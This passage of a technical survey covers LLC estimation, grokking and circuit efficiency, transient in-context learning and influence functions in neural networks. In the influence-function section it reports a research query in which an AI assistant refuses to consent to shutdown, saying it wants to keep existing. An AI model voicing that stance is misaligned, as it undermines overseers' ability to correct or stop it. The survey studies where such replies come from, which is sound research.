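This is 1/2 only when γ is small compared with 2nβk. Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to 21.7 and report a γ of 100 for the language model. With those values, the estimate is 0.15 for a loss of w² and 0.49 for a loss of 100w², although the true LLC is 1/2 for both. The estimates therefore depend partly on curvature, which does not affect the true LLC. Using the same settings at every checkpoint makes the comparison fair, but a change in curvature alone could still change the estimated LLC.

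Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with curvature in the regression model. Two standard summaries of the Hessian revealed only one of the four stage boundaries, so the LLC curve contained information that those summaries lacked. However, the largest curvatures dominate both summaries, whereas each direction contributes at most 1/2 to the LLC in the formula above. A count of moderately curved directions might have revealed the same boundaries as the LLC.

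The sampler's step size also affects the estimate. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compared five samplers on deep linear networks with known coefficients. At the step sizes where plain SGLD was right on average, a significant fraction of its runs broke down numerically. It also underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate solutions, where the LLC is lowest, but was accurate at more typical ones. This error is a concern for studies of training because the checkpoints they compare may differ in how degenerate they are.

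Two samplers that adapt the step size for each weight were accurate over a wider range of settings and more often put the coefficients in the right order. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend the one based on RMSProp, an optimiser that adjusts step sizes much as Adam does. In their tests on individual attention heads in a four-layer language model, the RMSProp sampler gave consistent curves over training, while plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp sampler failed obviously, whereas SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number.

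Hoogland et al. and Wang et al. both used SGLD. Wang et al. acknowledge that they can't guarantee the accuracy of their values and rely on the *order* of the heads being right. Their ablations and clustering independently support that order. Existing proofs that SGLD converges don't guarantee accuracy either, because they assume that the gradient does not grow too fast, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks violate this assumption. The same kind of sampling also underlies Bayesian influence functions, which estimate the effect of single training examples, and susceptibilities, which measure how a component responds to a shift in the data.

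### From a change in the curve to a circuit

Even an accurate LLC estimate can change for reasons other than a new circuit. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, and found that a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum each led to a lower LLC. Learning rates usually change during language-model training, so a bend in the LLC curve could reflect the learning-rate schedule. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to stand out in the curve for a whole model, so a small circuit could form without visibly affecting it.

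The refined LLC reduces the second problem by measuring one head at a time, but it does not show what the head does. In every case so far, researchers have used other tools, including attention scores, ablations and composition scores, to find out what changed. The LLC can therefore suggest when and where to look, and unlike a prefix-matching score, it does not require researchers to specify the circuit beforehand.

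Researchers have also applied the method to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) followed a toy model that learned to move to a goal. At first the model moved up or left with equal probability, and by the last stage it went straight to the goal. Over 25 random seeds, the LLC in the first stage stayed at 28.4 ± 5.7. The stages were already visible in the model's regret, a measure of how far its reward falls short of the best possible, so the experiment tests whether the LLC follows known stages, not whether it can find unknown ones.

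Barez and colleagues describe the evidence for the LLC as largely retrospective, because researchers have detected transitions and matched them to known events only after training. They write that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened, and no attempt appears to have been published since. Prediction is difficult with Hoogland and colleagues' definition of stages, because a plateau in a noisy curve can be recognised only once the curve starts to move again, and because their smoothing uses checkpoints from before and after each point.

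Forecasting a circuit with the LLC would need a rule fixed in advance and applied only to the checkpoints available so far. For induction heads, the rule would also have to improve on simpler predictors, such as the formula of Aoyama and colleagues or Dong's rule based on the previous-token head. The LLC would be more valuable for circuits that have no such predictor, but forecasts for those circuits are also the hardest to check.

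## Why does training settle on one mechanism when another would also fit the data?

A full explanation of a circuit has to identify the conditions under which training produces it rather than another mechanism that fits the data. The explanation is most convincing when it predicts the effect of changing those conditions. Researchers have studied several cases of competing mechanisms in small transformers, and their explanations differ in how well they predict such effects.

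### Memorising sums and learning to add

In grokking, a network first fits its training data and only much later gets new examples right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Their training set held 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it rose to nearly 100 percent.

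The finished network adds numbers by rotating around a circle, much as one adds hours on a clock. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113. It combines these with the sine and cosine for b to get those for a + b, using standard trigonometric identities, and then scores each possible answer c:

logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here α_k is the weight on frequency k. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. If the network used only k = 1, with weight 1, the right answer would score 1 and the next number up would score 0.998. The network instead used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If each has weight 1, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers on either side of it score about −2. Accuracy fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, and performance improved slightly when they removed all the others.

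This gave Nanda and colleagues two measures to apply to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept, so it measures how well the addition circuit works alone. Excluded loss is the loss when those frequencies are removed, so it measures how well everything else works. Both changed gradually before the jump in accuracy on new pairs. They divided training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, in which weight decay removes the memorised solution. The jump came during cleanup, after the circuit had formed. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which summarises this work, noise from the memorised solution had been masking the circuit's answers.

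These measurements show when the circuit formed, but not why training built a second mechanism when the first already fitted every training example.

### Which circuit needs less weight

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a reason based on weight decay, which they write as a penalty on large weights:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

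In this formula, α is the strength of the penalty. A network that gets every training example right can still lower its prediction loss by making its logits larger, which makes its answers more confident. This usually takes larger weights, which increase the penalty. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces large logits from small weights. Training can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening an efficient circuit and weakening an inefficient one, even when both give the right answers.

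Grokking occurs if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation, using two fixed lookup tables to stand in for the circuits. They slowed the general one down by making its strength a product of two factors, one of which started very small, as in the toy loss with parts that multiply. The simulation reproduced the delay before generalization. The delay disappeared when they made both circuits equally fast to learn, and the general circuit never took over when they made it less efficient.

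On this account, the amount of data should also matter, because a memorising circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, while a general circuit needs no change. Suppose that, to produce logits of a certain size, the general circuit needs 100 units of squared weight and the memorising circuit needs one unit for every 20 examples. The memorising circuit then needs less weight than the general one with 1,000 examples (50 units) and more with 4,000 (200 units). The two need equal weight at 2,000 examples, the point that Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Stronger weight decay multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor, so it does not move this point.

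One experiment tested the assumption about the weight size each mechanism needs by training some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on enough data that the trigonometric circuit produced nearly all of the output. To produce logits of the same size, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the others did not.

More surprisingly, Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already generalised would return to memorising if it continued training on a small subset of the same data. Memorising a small enough subset takes smaller weights than generalising does, so accuracy on new examples would collapse, which they called *ungrokking*. In their experiments, accuracy dropped sharply once the subset was small enough, and the curves of accuracy against subset size almost overlapped for different strengths of weight decay, as predicted.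 They found the same pattern on other tasks.

Varma and colleagues also looked for networks that ended with a mixture of both circuits and middling accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs near the critical size clearly did. This is much weaker evidence than ungrokking, because the theory allowed such mixtures but did not require them. The theory predicted both when ungrokking should happen and what should make no difference to it, and Varma and colleagues knew of no earlier report of it.

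### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say their explanation is incomplete, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. Later papers add to the evidence that the explanation is incomplete. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks without weight decay generalised on modular arithmetic while their total weight kept growing. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites similar results from Kumar and colleagues on modular addition and from Golechha on images of digits.

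These results rule out the idea that weights must shrink for grokking to occur. They are weaker evidence against the efficiency explanation, which concerns weight per unit of logit. Without a penalty on weights, the logits can keep growing, so the total weight could rise even as the network shifts to a more efficient circuit. Something other than weight decay must then cause the shift, and one candidate is a bias towards a large margin, the gap between the right answer's logit and the next highest. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work that proved a trigonometric solution maximises the margin, and other work that linked margins to grokking.

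Weight decay still has a large effect on whether grokking happens. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a model with 12,000 parameters trained on addition modulo 10 generalised in 20 percent of runs with no weight decay, 27 percent at a strength of 0.01, 90 percent at 0.1 and none at 1.0, where the penalty was too strong for the model to learn. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper gives ten runs per setting, which can't produce a rate of 27 percent.

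In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), a network that had grokked a task about nested brackets lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when training continued without weight decay. The paper concludes that weight decay compresses the solution afterwards and does not drive generalisation. That seems too strong. Once a network fits the data and has no penalty on its weights, further training should change it little, so the circuit should also survive under Varma and colleagues' account. Testing whether weight decay drives generalisation would require removing it before the network generalises.

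*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) refines the account by describing the path that training takes. It argues that, once a network has memorised its data, weight decay moves it in whichever direction shrinks the weights fastest without raising the loss. The paper's smallest example is a model that should add three numbers:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The model's only training example is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which any three weights that sum to 3 will fit. The weights (3, 0, 0) fit it but give 6 instead of 11 for 2 + 5 + 4, while (1, 1, 1) add any three numbers correctly. The squares of (1, 1, 1) sum to 3, the smallest total for any weights that fit the example, compared with 9 for (3, 0, 0). From every starting point in the paper, the model first reached a solution that fitted the example and then moved straight towards (1, 1, 1). The argument explains why training moves towards small weights,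 but whether small weights generalise, as they do here, depends on the task.

Efficiency also doesn't determine which version of the addition circuit forms. Networks can use different sets of frequencies, and Varma and colleagues suggest that the random starting weights determine which set training finds. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains this with a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some features come to dominate because they start with an advantage. The learning rule also matters. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that an intervention on the gradients changed the circuit by changing the ratio between each neuron's gradient and its weight decay. When both were scaled by the same factor, the usual circuit formed. The preference for efficient circuits may therefore explain why a network stops memorising, but explaining why it uses particular frequencies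 requires further facts about the run.

### When the general solution comes first

Training can also move the other way, from a general solution to a specialised one. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict y from x after seeing earlier (x, y) pairs in the same sequence. In each sequence, y was a weighted sum of the eight numbers in x, plus noise. Each sequence used one set of weights, called a task, drawn from a fixed set of M tasks.

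Two methods make these predictions well. Ridge regression estimates the task from the examples in the context, with a slight pull toward zero, and works for any task. The specialised method averages the M training tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. Suppose x is a single number, the training tasks are 1 and −1, and the model has seen x = 1, y = 0.8. At the noise level in the paper, ridge regression estimates the task as 0.8/(1 + 0.125) = 0.71, while the specialised method estimates almost exactly 1. The specialised method does better on the training tasks but worse on a new task, such as 0.7.

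What the transformers learned depended on M:

| Number of training tasks | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Very few | Straight to the specialised method |
| 16 to 128 | Toward ridge regression, then to the specialised method |
| 182 and 256 | Ended somewhere between the two |
| 362 or more | To ridge regression, with no departure by the end |

In the second row, the loss on new tasks fell and then rose. Over 150,000 training steps, it was lowest at about step 2,600 with 16 training tasks and at about step 14,700 with 128.

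Carroll and colleagues explain the switch with the free-energy formula from singular learning theory, which at first favours the simpler solution, ridge regression, and later the more accurate, specialised method. Adding tasks should delay the switch. It shrinks the specialised method's advantage in loss, because a large set of tasks resembles the full range of possible tasks, and it makes that method more complex, because the network has more tasks to store. In the earlier worked example, the two solutions tied at 19,800 examples. Halving the loss gap moves the tie to about 43,000, and doubling the LLC gap as well moves it to about 91,000.

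The measurements partly agree with this explanation. The loss gap between the two ideal methods shrank as M grew. The estimated LLC of transformers that ended up specialised rose with M and passed that of the ridge solution near the values of M where the detour began. But above 32 tasks the estimate stopped rising, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect from the explanation. They suggest that these transformers had only partly learned the specialised method.

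A bigger difficulty is that the transformers above the threshold never left ridge regression. According to the formula, every model eventually should, since the specialised method always has at least a slightly lower loss. The transformers may have lacked the capacity to store so many tasks, trained for too short a time, or lost the ability to change. Gradient descent also may not follow the Bayesian formula here. Carroll and colleagues considered all of these explanations and reached no firm conclusion. Tracking the LLC during training did not settle the matter either. For some of the smaller values of M in the second row, the LLC spiked at about the time of the switch, but for larger values the spike was weaker or missing, perhaps because a general fall in the LLC hid it.

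The formula also doesn't explain why networks memorise first in grokking. If a general solution fits the training data as well as memorising does and has a lower LLC, the formula predicts that training will favour it from the beginning. Carroll and colleagues say that smaller terms, which the simple formula leaves out, could account for the early memorising.

This explanation mostly accounts for results that researchers already had. Panwar and colleagues had reported the detour through ridge regression before Carroll and colleagues tried to explain it. The LLC measurements did test the explanation, because they could have contradicted it, but no one has yet used it to predict a new kind of behaviour. Its clearest prediction beyond the known cases, that models always eventually stop using ridge regression, has so far failed.

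### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues found that bursty data with many classes led transformers to read labels from the context instead of memorising them. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers in the same setting for up to 100 times as many steps. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. The model could have solved every training sequence from the context alone, so the data did not force it to rely less on the context.

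Making the model deeper did not prevent the fading. Using more classes slowed it, as did a moderately Zipfian distribution of classes. A penalty on squared weights seemed to stop it altogether. Varma and colleagues suggest that efficiency explains this too, since reading from the context is a general rule and weight decay should favour it when there is enough data to memorise. Their explanation fits the result, but they did not test it.

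This left open why in-context learning appears at all if training eventually replaces it with something else. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied this question in a two-layer transformer without MLPs (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, 2025). They used the two-image task from the clamping experiments, but kept each class's label the same throughout training. The model's final strategy was a hybrid. It had memorized the label for the query's class, but could give that label only if it appeared somewhere in the context. When they swapped the two labels in the context, the model followed the new pairing early in training, but later gave the label it had memorized.

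The two strategies share their second layer. When Singh and colleagues put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, the models behaved much as they originally had at every stage after the initial plateau. The change happened in the first layer, whose heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. The induction heads remained in the second layer, but their function changed because they received different information.

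Because the two strategies share a layer, each can help the other form. A new model learned very slowly on data that only in-context learning could solve, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer from a finished model that used the hybrid strategy. Since that finished model had earlier gone through a phase of in-context learning, they repeated the test with second layers from a model trained only on data suited to the hybrid. Layers taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into that run still helped, but earlier and later ones did not. Once a model had fully learned the hybrid strategy, in-context learning never appeared, even when the data allowed it.

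They summarised this in a toy loss. With single numbers in place of their vectors, it is

L = [(1 − abc)² + μ] × (1 − dbc)² + α(ad)²

The product abc stands for in-context learning and dbc for the hybrid. Both share b and c, which represent the second layer. The last term penalises having both a and d, which represent the two uses of the first layer. In the full version, d is a longer vector than a, so it is slower to learn. If a, b and c reach 1 while d is still 0, the loss is μ. If d later replaces a, the loss falls to 0. In-context learning therefore appears first because it is faster to learn, and the hybrid later replaces it because in-context learning leaves a small error μ.

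This suggests that in-context learning, the faster strategy, would last if its error μ were zero, because replacing it could not lower the loss any further. Singh and colleagues thought the error might come from having to match two different drawings of the same character, so they made the matching image in the context identical to the query. In-context learning then persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs, but that comparison is less clear because, without this change, the model had only partly lost in-context learning by the end of the run.

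This explanation predicted something new and pointed to a specific change in the data. The result may also be relevant to language models, where a repeated word usually produces exactly the same token, so an induction head can match it exactly. However, these experiments did not use text, and language models learn to use context for many other reasons.

### Copying by position or by content

In the previous cases, one mechanism replaced another during training. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, asked which of two mechanisms gets stronger in the first place. Their sequences contain a trigger token followed by an output token. The same trigger appears again later, and the model must then repeat the output. Each trigger comes after the same number of irrelevant tokens, ℓ.

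If ℓ is 3, the output is at position 5 and the second trigger is at position 9. An induction head would solve this, but the model can also learn the rule "at position 9, copy position 5", which works perfectly on the training data. The two rules give different answers on a test sequence with one irrelevant token before the first trigger and five before the second. The second trigger is still at position 9, but the correct output is now at position 3.

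Kawata and colleagues calculated what a single large gradient step does to the attention weights in a one-layer transformer. Each sequence strengthens both rules by an amount roughly proportional to 1/ℓ. The induction rule is the same for every ℓ, so these contributions add up. The positional rule is different for each ℓ, so its strength is split among many separate associations. The balance depends on what they call the max-sum ratio:

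R = (largest value of q_ℓ/ℓ) / (sum of q_ℓ/ℓ over all ℓ)

where q_ℓ is the share of sequences with that ℓ. If ℓ is always 3, R is 1. If ℓ is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 8, R is 0.27, and if it ranges from 10 to 15, R is 0.20. Longer gaps therefore help even when the range is no wider.

More kinds of trigger make the induction head harder to learn, because the model must learn to recognise each one, while the positional rule works the same way for every trigger. Kawata and colleagues prove that the model learns to copy correctly at any position if R is below a threshold proportional to 1/(number of triggers), and fails on some sequences if R is above another threshold of the same form. The theorem does not give the thresholds' exact values, but it leads to a recipe for keeping sequences short while still favouring the induction head. If the threshold were exactly 1/4 for four triggers,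 the mix with the shortest average sequence would have gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of sequences.

Their experiments agreed with the theory. Accuracy on rearranged sequences improved as the range of gaps widened, and models with more triggers needed a wider range. When models failed, they often made the mistakes the theory predicted, copying the token either from where the output would have been if the two gaps had been equal or from the earliest output position in the training data. These predictions are new and fairly specific, although the general idea that varied data discourages shortcuts was already familiar.

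The result adds a condition to the findings of Aoyama and colleagues on repetition, because even when the pair always repeats, as it does in this task, the model may not rely on induction if position predicts the answer just as well. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. The theory gives the model the identity of the previous token, so it does not explain how the previous-token head forms. In a three-layer transformer whose weights were all trained together using AdamW, more varied gaps still favoured induction, but the change was more gradual. Kawata and colleagues also gave each position its own code, and they leave open which shortcuts would arise in models that encode the distance between tokens instead.

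## How do influence functions link a model's behaviour to training examples?

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if a single training example counted for slightly more or less. They work on a much finer scale than the experiments on competing mechanisms, which changed whole datasets, for example by adding tasks or varying the gaps between tokens. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Because the estimate needs no retraining, researchers can score millions of examples with it, but they disagree about what the scores mean in a neural network.

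### From one example to one prediction

Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimise J(θ), the average loss over N examples. Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε, so that training would minimise

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

The best weights now depend on ε. Wherever they are, the gradient there must be zero:

∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

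H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian of J, which describes its curvature. The formula tells us how the weights move. To find how some quantity f moves with them, multiply by the gradient of f. Removing z altogether means setting ε = −1/N, so

change in f on removing z ≈ (1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Usually f is the model's loss on a chosen piece of text, called the query. A positive score then means removing z would raise the loss, so z supported the model's prediction. But f can be any quantity that varies smoothly with the weights, including a measurement on a single attention head.

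The calculation is short for a model that is a single number, θ, fitted to the data 1, 2 and 6. With a loss of ½(θ − x)² for each number x, the best θ is the mean, 3. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient of the loss on 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The estimated change in θ from removing 6 is therefore (1/3) × (−3) = −1, which gives θ = 2, whereas refitting to 1 and 2 gives their mean, 1.5.

The estimate falls short because it follows a straight line, while the exact answer follows a curve:

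θ(ε) = (3 + 6ε)/(1 + ε)

The formula uses the slope of this curve at ε = 0, which is 3, but the curve gets steeper as ε falls to −1/3. The error shrinks as the dataset grows. For the mean of N numbers, the estimated change is (N − 1)/N of the true one, so with 1,000 numbers the estimate is only 0.1 percent too small.

If the query is 5, its loss at θ = 3 is 2, and the gradient of that loss is −2. The formula predicts that removing 6 would raise the loss by 2 and that removing 1 would lower it by 1.33. The loss would actually rise by 4.1 and fall by 1.5. Both estimates are too small, but they have the right sign, since 6 is helpful for this query and 1 is harmful. This is enough for most uses of influence functions, because researchers mainly look at which examples rank highest.

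### What the inverse Hessian does

Without the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, the score would measure only whether the training example and the query push the weights in the same direction. H⁻¹ accounts for the rest of the training data. If the loss curves steeply along some direction, moving that way would worsen predictions on many other examples, so the weights would hardly move, whereas they would move a long way along a flat direction.

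Imagine two weights with curvatures of 100 and 1, and a query whose gradient is (1, 1). Example A has a gradient of (10, 0), and example B has (0, 1). If we ignore curvature, A scores 10 and B scores 1. Dividing by each weight's curvature gives A a score of 0.1 and leaves B at 1, which reverses their order.

Nobody can compute the inverse Hessian for a language model. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 52 billion weights would need about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, and the computation needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width. An older method, LiSSA, avoids storing the matrix and approximates the answer in repeated steps. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate answer often requires thousands of steps.

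The Hessian of a network that has not finished training can also have negative curvature, and along perfectly flat directions the formula divides by zero. Barez and colleagues say that the original formula performs poorly in practice. Researchers therefore replace the Hessian, H, with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is computed as if the model's outputs changed linearly with the weights, so it never has negative curvature. The damping term λI adds a small amount of curvature in every direction.

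Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation affordable with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It works in three steps:

1. Treat the layers as independent, so that each has its own smaller matrix.
2. Within a layer, use the fact that each weight's gradient is the product of an input to the layer and a gradient at its output. Assume that these two vary independently. The layer's matrix then splits into a small matrix A for the inputs and a small matrix S for the output gradients, and one can invert each separately.
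3. Keep the directions that A and S pick out, but measure the curvature along each of them directly from the data.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full matrix would have a trillion entries, while A and S have only a million each.

The third step, the eigenvalue correction, corrects some of the error introduced by the second. Suppose that for one weight, the squared input is 3 and the squared output gradient is 1 on half the tokens, and these values are swapped on the rest. Multiplying the two averages gives a curvature of 2 × 2 = 4, but the average of the actual products is 3, which is the value the correction would use.

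Calculating the gradient of every candidate training example also takes a lot of compute. Grosse and colleagues reduced this by handling dozens of queries in one pass over the training text, and by first discarding unlikely candidates with a keyword filter.

### Influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four language models. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) lists their sizes as 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest models previously studied with influence functions had about 300 million. Their best-known query was a conversation in which a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses, saying that it would like to continue existing and learning.

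For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared phrases with this reply but little of its meaning. One described an Israeli governing coalition that had lost the right to "continue existing". For the largest model, the top passage came from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal does not want its human crew to leave, and the second was about a man close to death in a desert. Queries about arithmetic showed the same trend. For one word problem, the small model's top passage shared only the word "clip", while the large model's top passage contained reasoning about a similar problem.

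Grosse and colleagues also translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the same ten English passages on the translated queries. This influence was considerably stronger in larger models. A small share of the training text accounted for most of the influence on a typical query, but no single passage had enough influence to suggest that the model was reciting it.

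A passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. With the order reversed, its influence fell almost to zero. This result fits less well with the picture of growing abstraction.

All of these findings come from pretrained models, although a fine-tuned model wrote the shutdown reply. Grosse and colleagues could search only part of the training text, so they probably missed passages with more influence than the ones they found. They also computed influence only through the MLP weights. An induction head's weights are in the attention layers, so the scores left out any effect a passage had on those weights.

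Grosse and colleagues' check on accuracy was also limited. EK-FAC did about as well as the much slower LiSSA, but they measured both against a substitute for retraining, described next. They did not test how closely that substitute matches what happens in training, and they expected it to miss the formation of complex circuits.

### What the number estimates in a network that has not converged

The derivation assumed that training had reached the one best setting of the weights. Networks have many equally good settings, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the resulting error into five parts:

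- **Warm start:** the formula describes a move away from the finished weights, while retraining begins again from the initial ones.
- **Proximity:** damping keeps the new weights close to the old.
- **Non-convergence:** further training would change an unfinished network even with no example removed.
- **Linearisation:** the formula follows a straight line.
- **Solver:** the calculation of H⁻¹ is approximate.

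Estimating the mean of 1, 2 and 6 shows how the third part arises. Suppose training stops at 2, before it reaches the mean of 3. Training to the end without the 6 would give 1.5, which is only 0.5 lower. That difference combines a rise of 1 from finishing the training with a fall of 1.5 from losing the 6. The influence formula, applied at 2, gives a change of −1.33, which is closer to the −1.5 caused by losing the 6 than the −0.5 found by retraining.

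In the networks that Bae and colleagues tested, the first three parts made up most of the error. They concluded that influence functions answer a different question from the one people usually ask, and they wrote that question down. Start from the finished weights θ_s and minimise

average mismatch with the old predictions + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)|θ − θ_s|²

The solution, as a function of ε, is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes how the trained model responds when ε changes how much one example's loss counts, while penalties keep the model's other predictions and its weights close to their original values. The damped Gauss-Newton formula gives the slope of this response at ε = 0, so *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the formula as an exact influence on a different object.

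To compare the two questions, Bae and colleagues trained image classifiers, removed 20 random examples one at a time, and measured the change in test loss. The table shows, for images of handwritten digits, how well influence scores correlated with the change measured for each question.

| Network | Retrained from the start | Trained further from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
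| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 removals, a correlation of 0.4 in either direction could easily be chance, so the first two columns show little relation. Influence scores match the PBRF closely in every network. In logistic regression, where there is only one best parameter setting and training reached it, they also matched full retraining.

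If training had contained no repeated text, an induction head might never have formed. The PBRF cannot represent that case, because it starts from a model that already has the head and holds its predictions nearly fixed. Bae and colleagues also found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more examples, and a circuit that depends on a general property of text probably depends on very many of them.

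Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several language-model tasks and found that they performed poorly on most. They attribute this partly to errors in approximating H⁻¹ and uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, both of which are on Bae's list. They also give a more basic reason, which is that a change in the weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

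### An average retraining or this particular run

The question "What would the model be like without this document?" can be about the average over many training runs, each with its own random starting weights and data order, or about the run that actually took place, with everything else held fixed.

The average is hard to measure because one document changes so little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that removing a document raises the loss on a query by 0.001 nats, and that runs with different seeds differ by about 0.01 nats. For the effect to be twice its standard error, one would need 800 runs with the document and 800 without. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, cite earlier work showing that the effect of leaving out one example is highly sensitive to randomness in retraining.

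For a specific component, the average may not be meaningful. With another seed, induction could form in a different head, so a question about head 6 only makes sense for the run that produced it. Fixing the seed makes the comparison fairer but doesn't guarantee that influence scores will match. Bae and colleagues retrained from the same starting weights each time, and the correlations in their first column were still poor.

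### Following the training path

Instead of perturbing the finished model, one can add up what an example did each time training used it. If a step on example z moves the weights by −η∇L(z), the loss on a query q falls by about η ∇L(q) · ∇L(z). TracIn, a method from 2020, sums this over all the steps that used z:

TracIn(z, q) = Σ η_t ∇L(q, θ_t) · ∇L(z, θ_t)

In practice, researchers evaluate the gradients at a few saved checkpoints. The method needs no Hessian and does not assume that training has converged.

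TracIn can disagree with the influence formula even about whether an example helped. In the small example, suppose training starts at θ = 0 and the first step is on the number 1, with a step size of 0.5. This moves θ to 0.5, and the loss on the query, 5, falls from 12.5 to 10.1. TracIn estimates this drop as 2.5, so the example counts as helpful. Under the influence formula, evaluated at the final θ of 3, the same example is harmful because it now pulls θ away from 5. Both answers are reasonable, and they show that an example's effect can depend on when the model trains on it.

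However, TracIn counts only the immediate effect of a step. Later steps may undo that effect or build on it. Each later step of gradient descent multiplies an earlier parameter change by (1 − ηh) along a direction with curvature h, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and h = 1, only 0.5 percent of the change remains after 50 steps, while in a flat direction (h = 0) all of it remains.

Unrolling methods keep track of this by following each push through the rest of training. If the curvature stays the same and the example pushes at every step, the surviving pushes add up to

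η + η(1 − ηh) + η(1 − ηh)² + … = 1/h

which is the inverse Hessian again. The influence formula is therefore a special case of unrolling, for a long run that stays in a region of constant curvature. A run in which a circuit forms is unlikely to meet that condition, because the loss changes shape as the parts develop.

Full unrolling has to account for every training step. SOURCE, a 2024 method, reduces the work by dividing the run into segments and treating the curvature within each as constant. MAGIC, from 2025, differentiates through the training run itself, so its estimates apply directly to that run. Sindlinger and colleagues write that both methods could match the effect of leaving an example out more closely, but did not test either because neither scales well to many queries.

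### Do influential examples have the right property?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores identify the training text from which a model learned something specific. For each grammatical pattern, they trained one GPT-2-style model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contained the pattern. They did the same for facts. They then kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since the removed sentences should be responsible for the full model's correct answers.

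They scored about 5 million sentences with three methods. One compares gradients with no correction for curvature. TrackStar estimates a correction from the gradients themselves, and K-FAC is EK-FAC without its last step. They used the methods to rank sentences by a contrast:

influence on the correct sentence − influence on an incorrect counterpart

The subtraction removes whatever the two scores have in common. Suppose a training sentence about an exhibition in Paris scores 0.30 for "Paris is in France" and 0.28 for "Paris is in Germany", while a sentence that places Paris in France scores 0.28 and 0.10. The exhibition sentence ranks higher on the first score alone but lower on the difference, which is 0.02 for the exhibition sentence and 0.18 for the other.

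The table shows results for their largest models, which trained on about 5 billion tokens.

| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Top-10 sentences with the property, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
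| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

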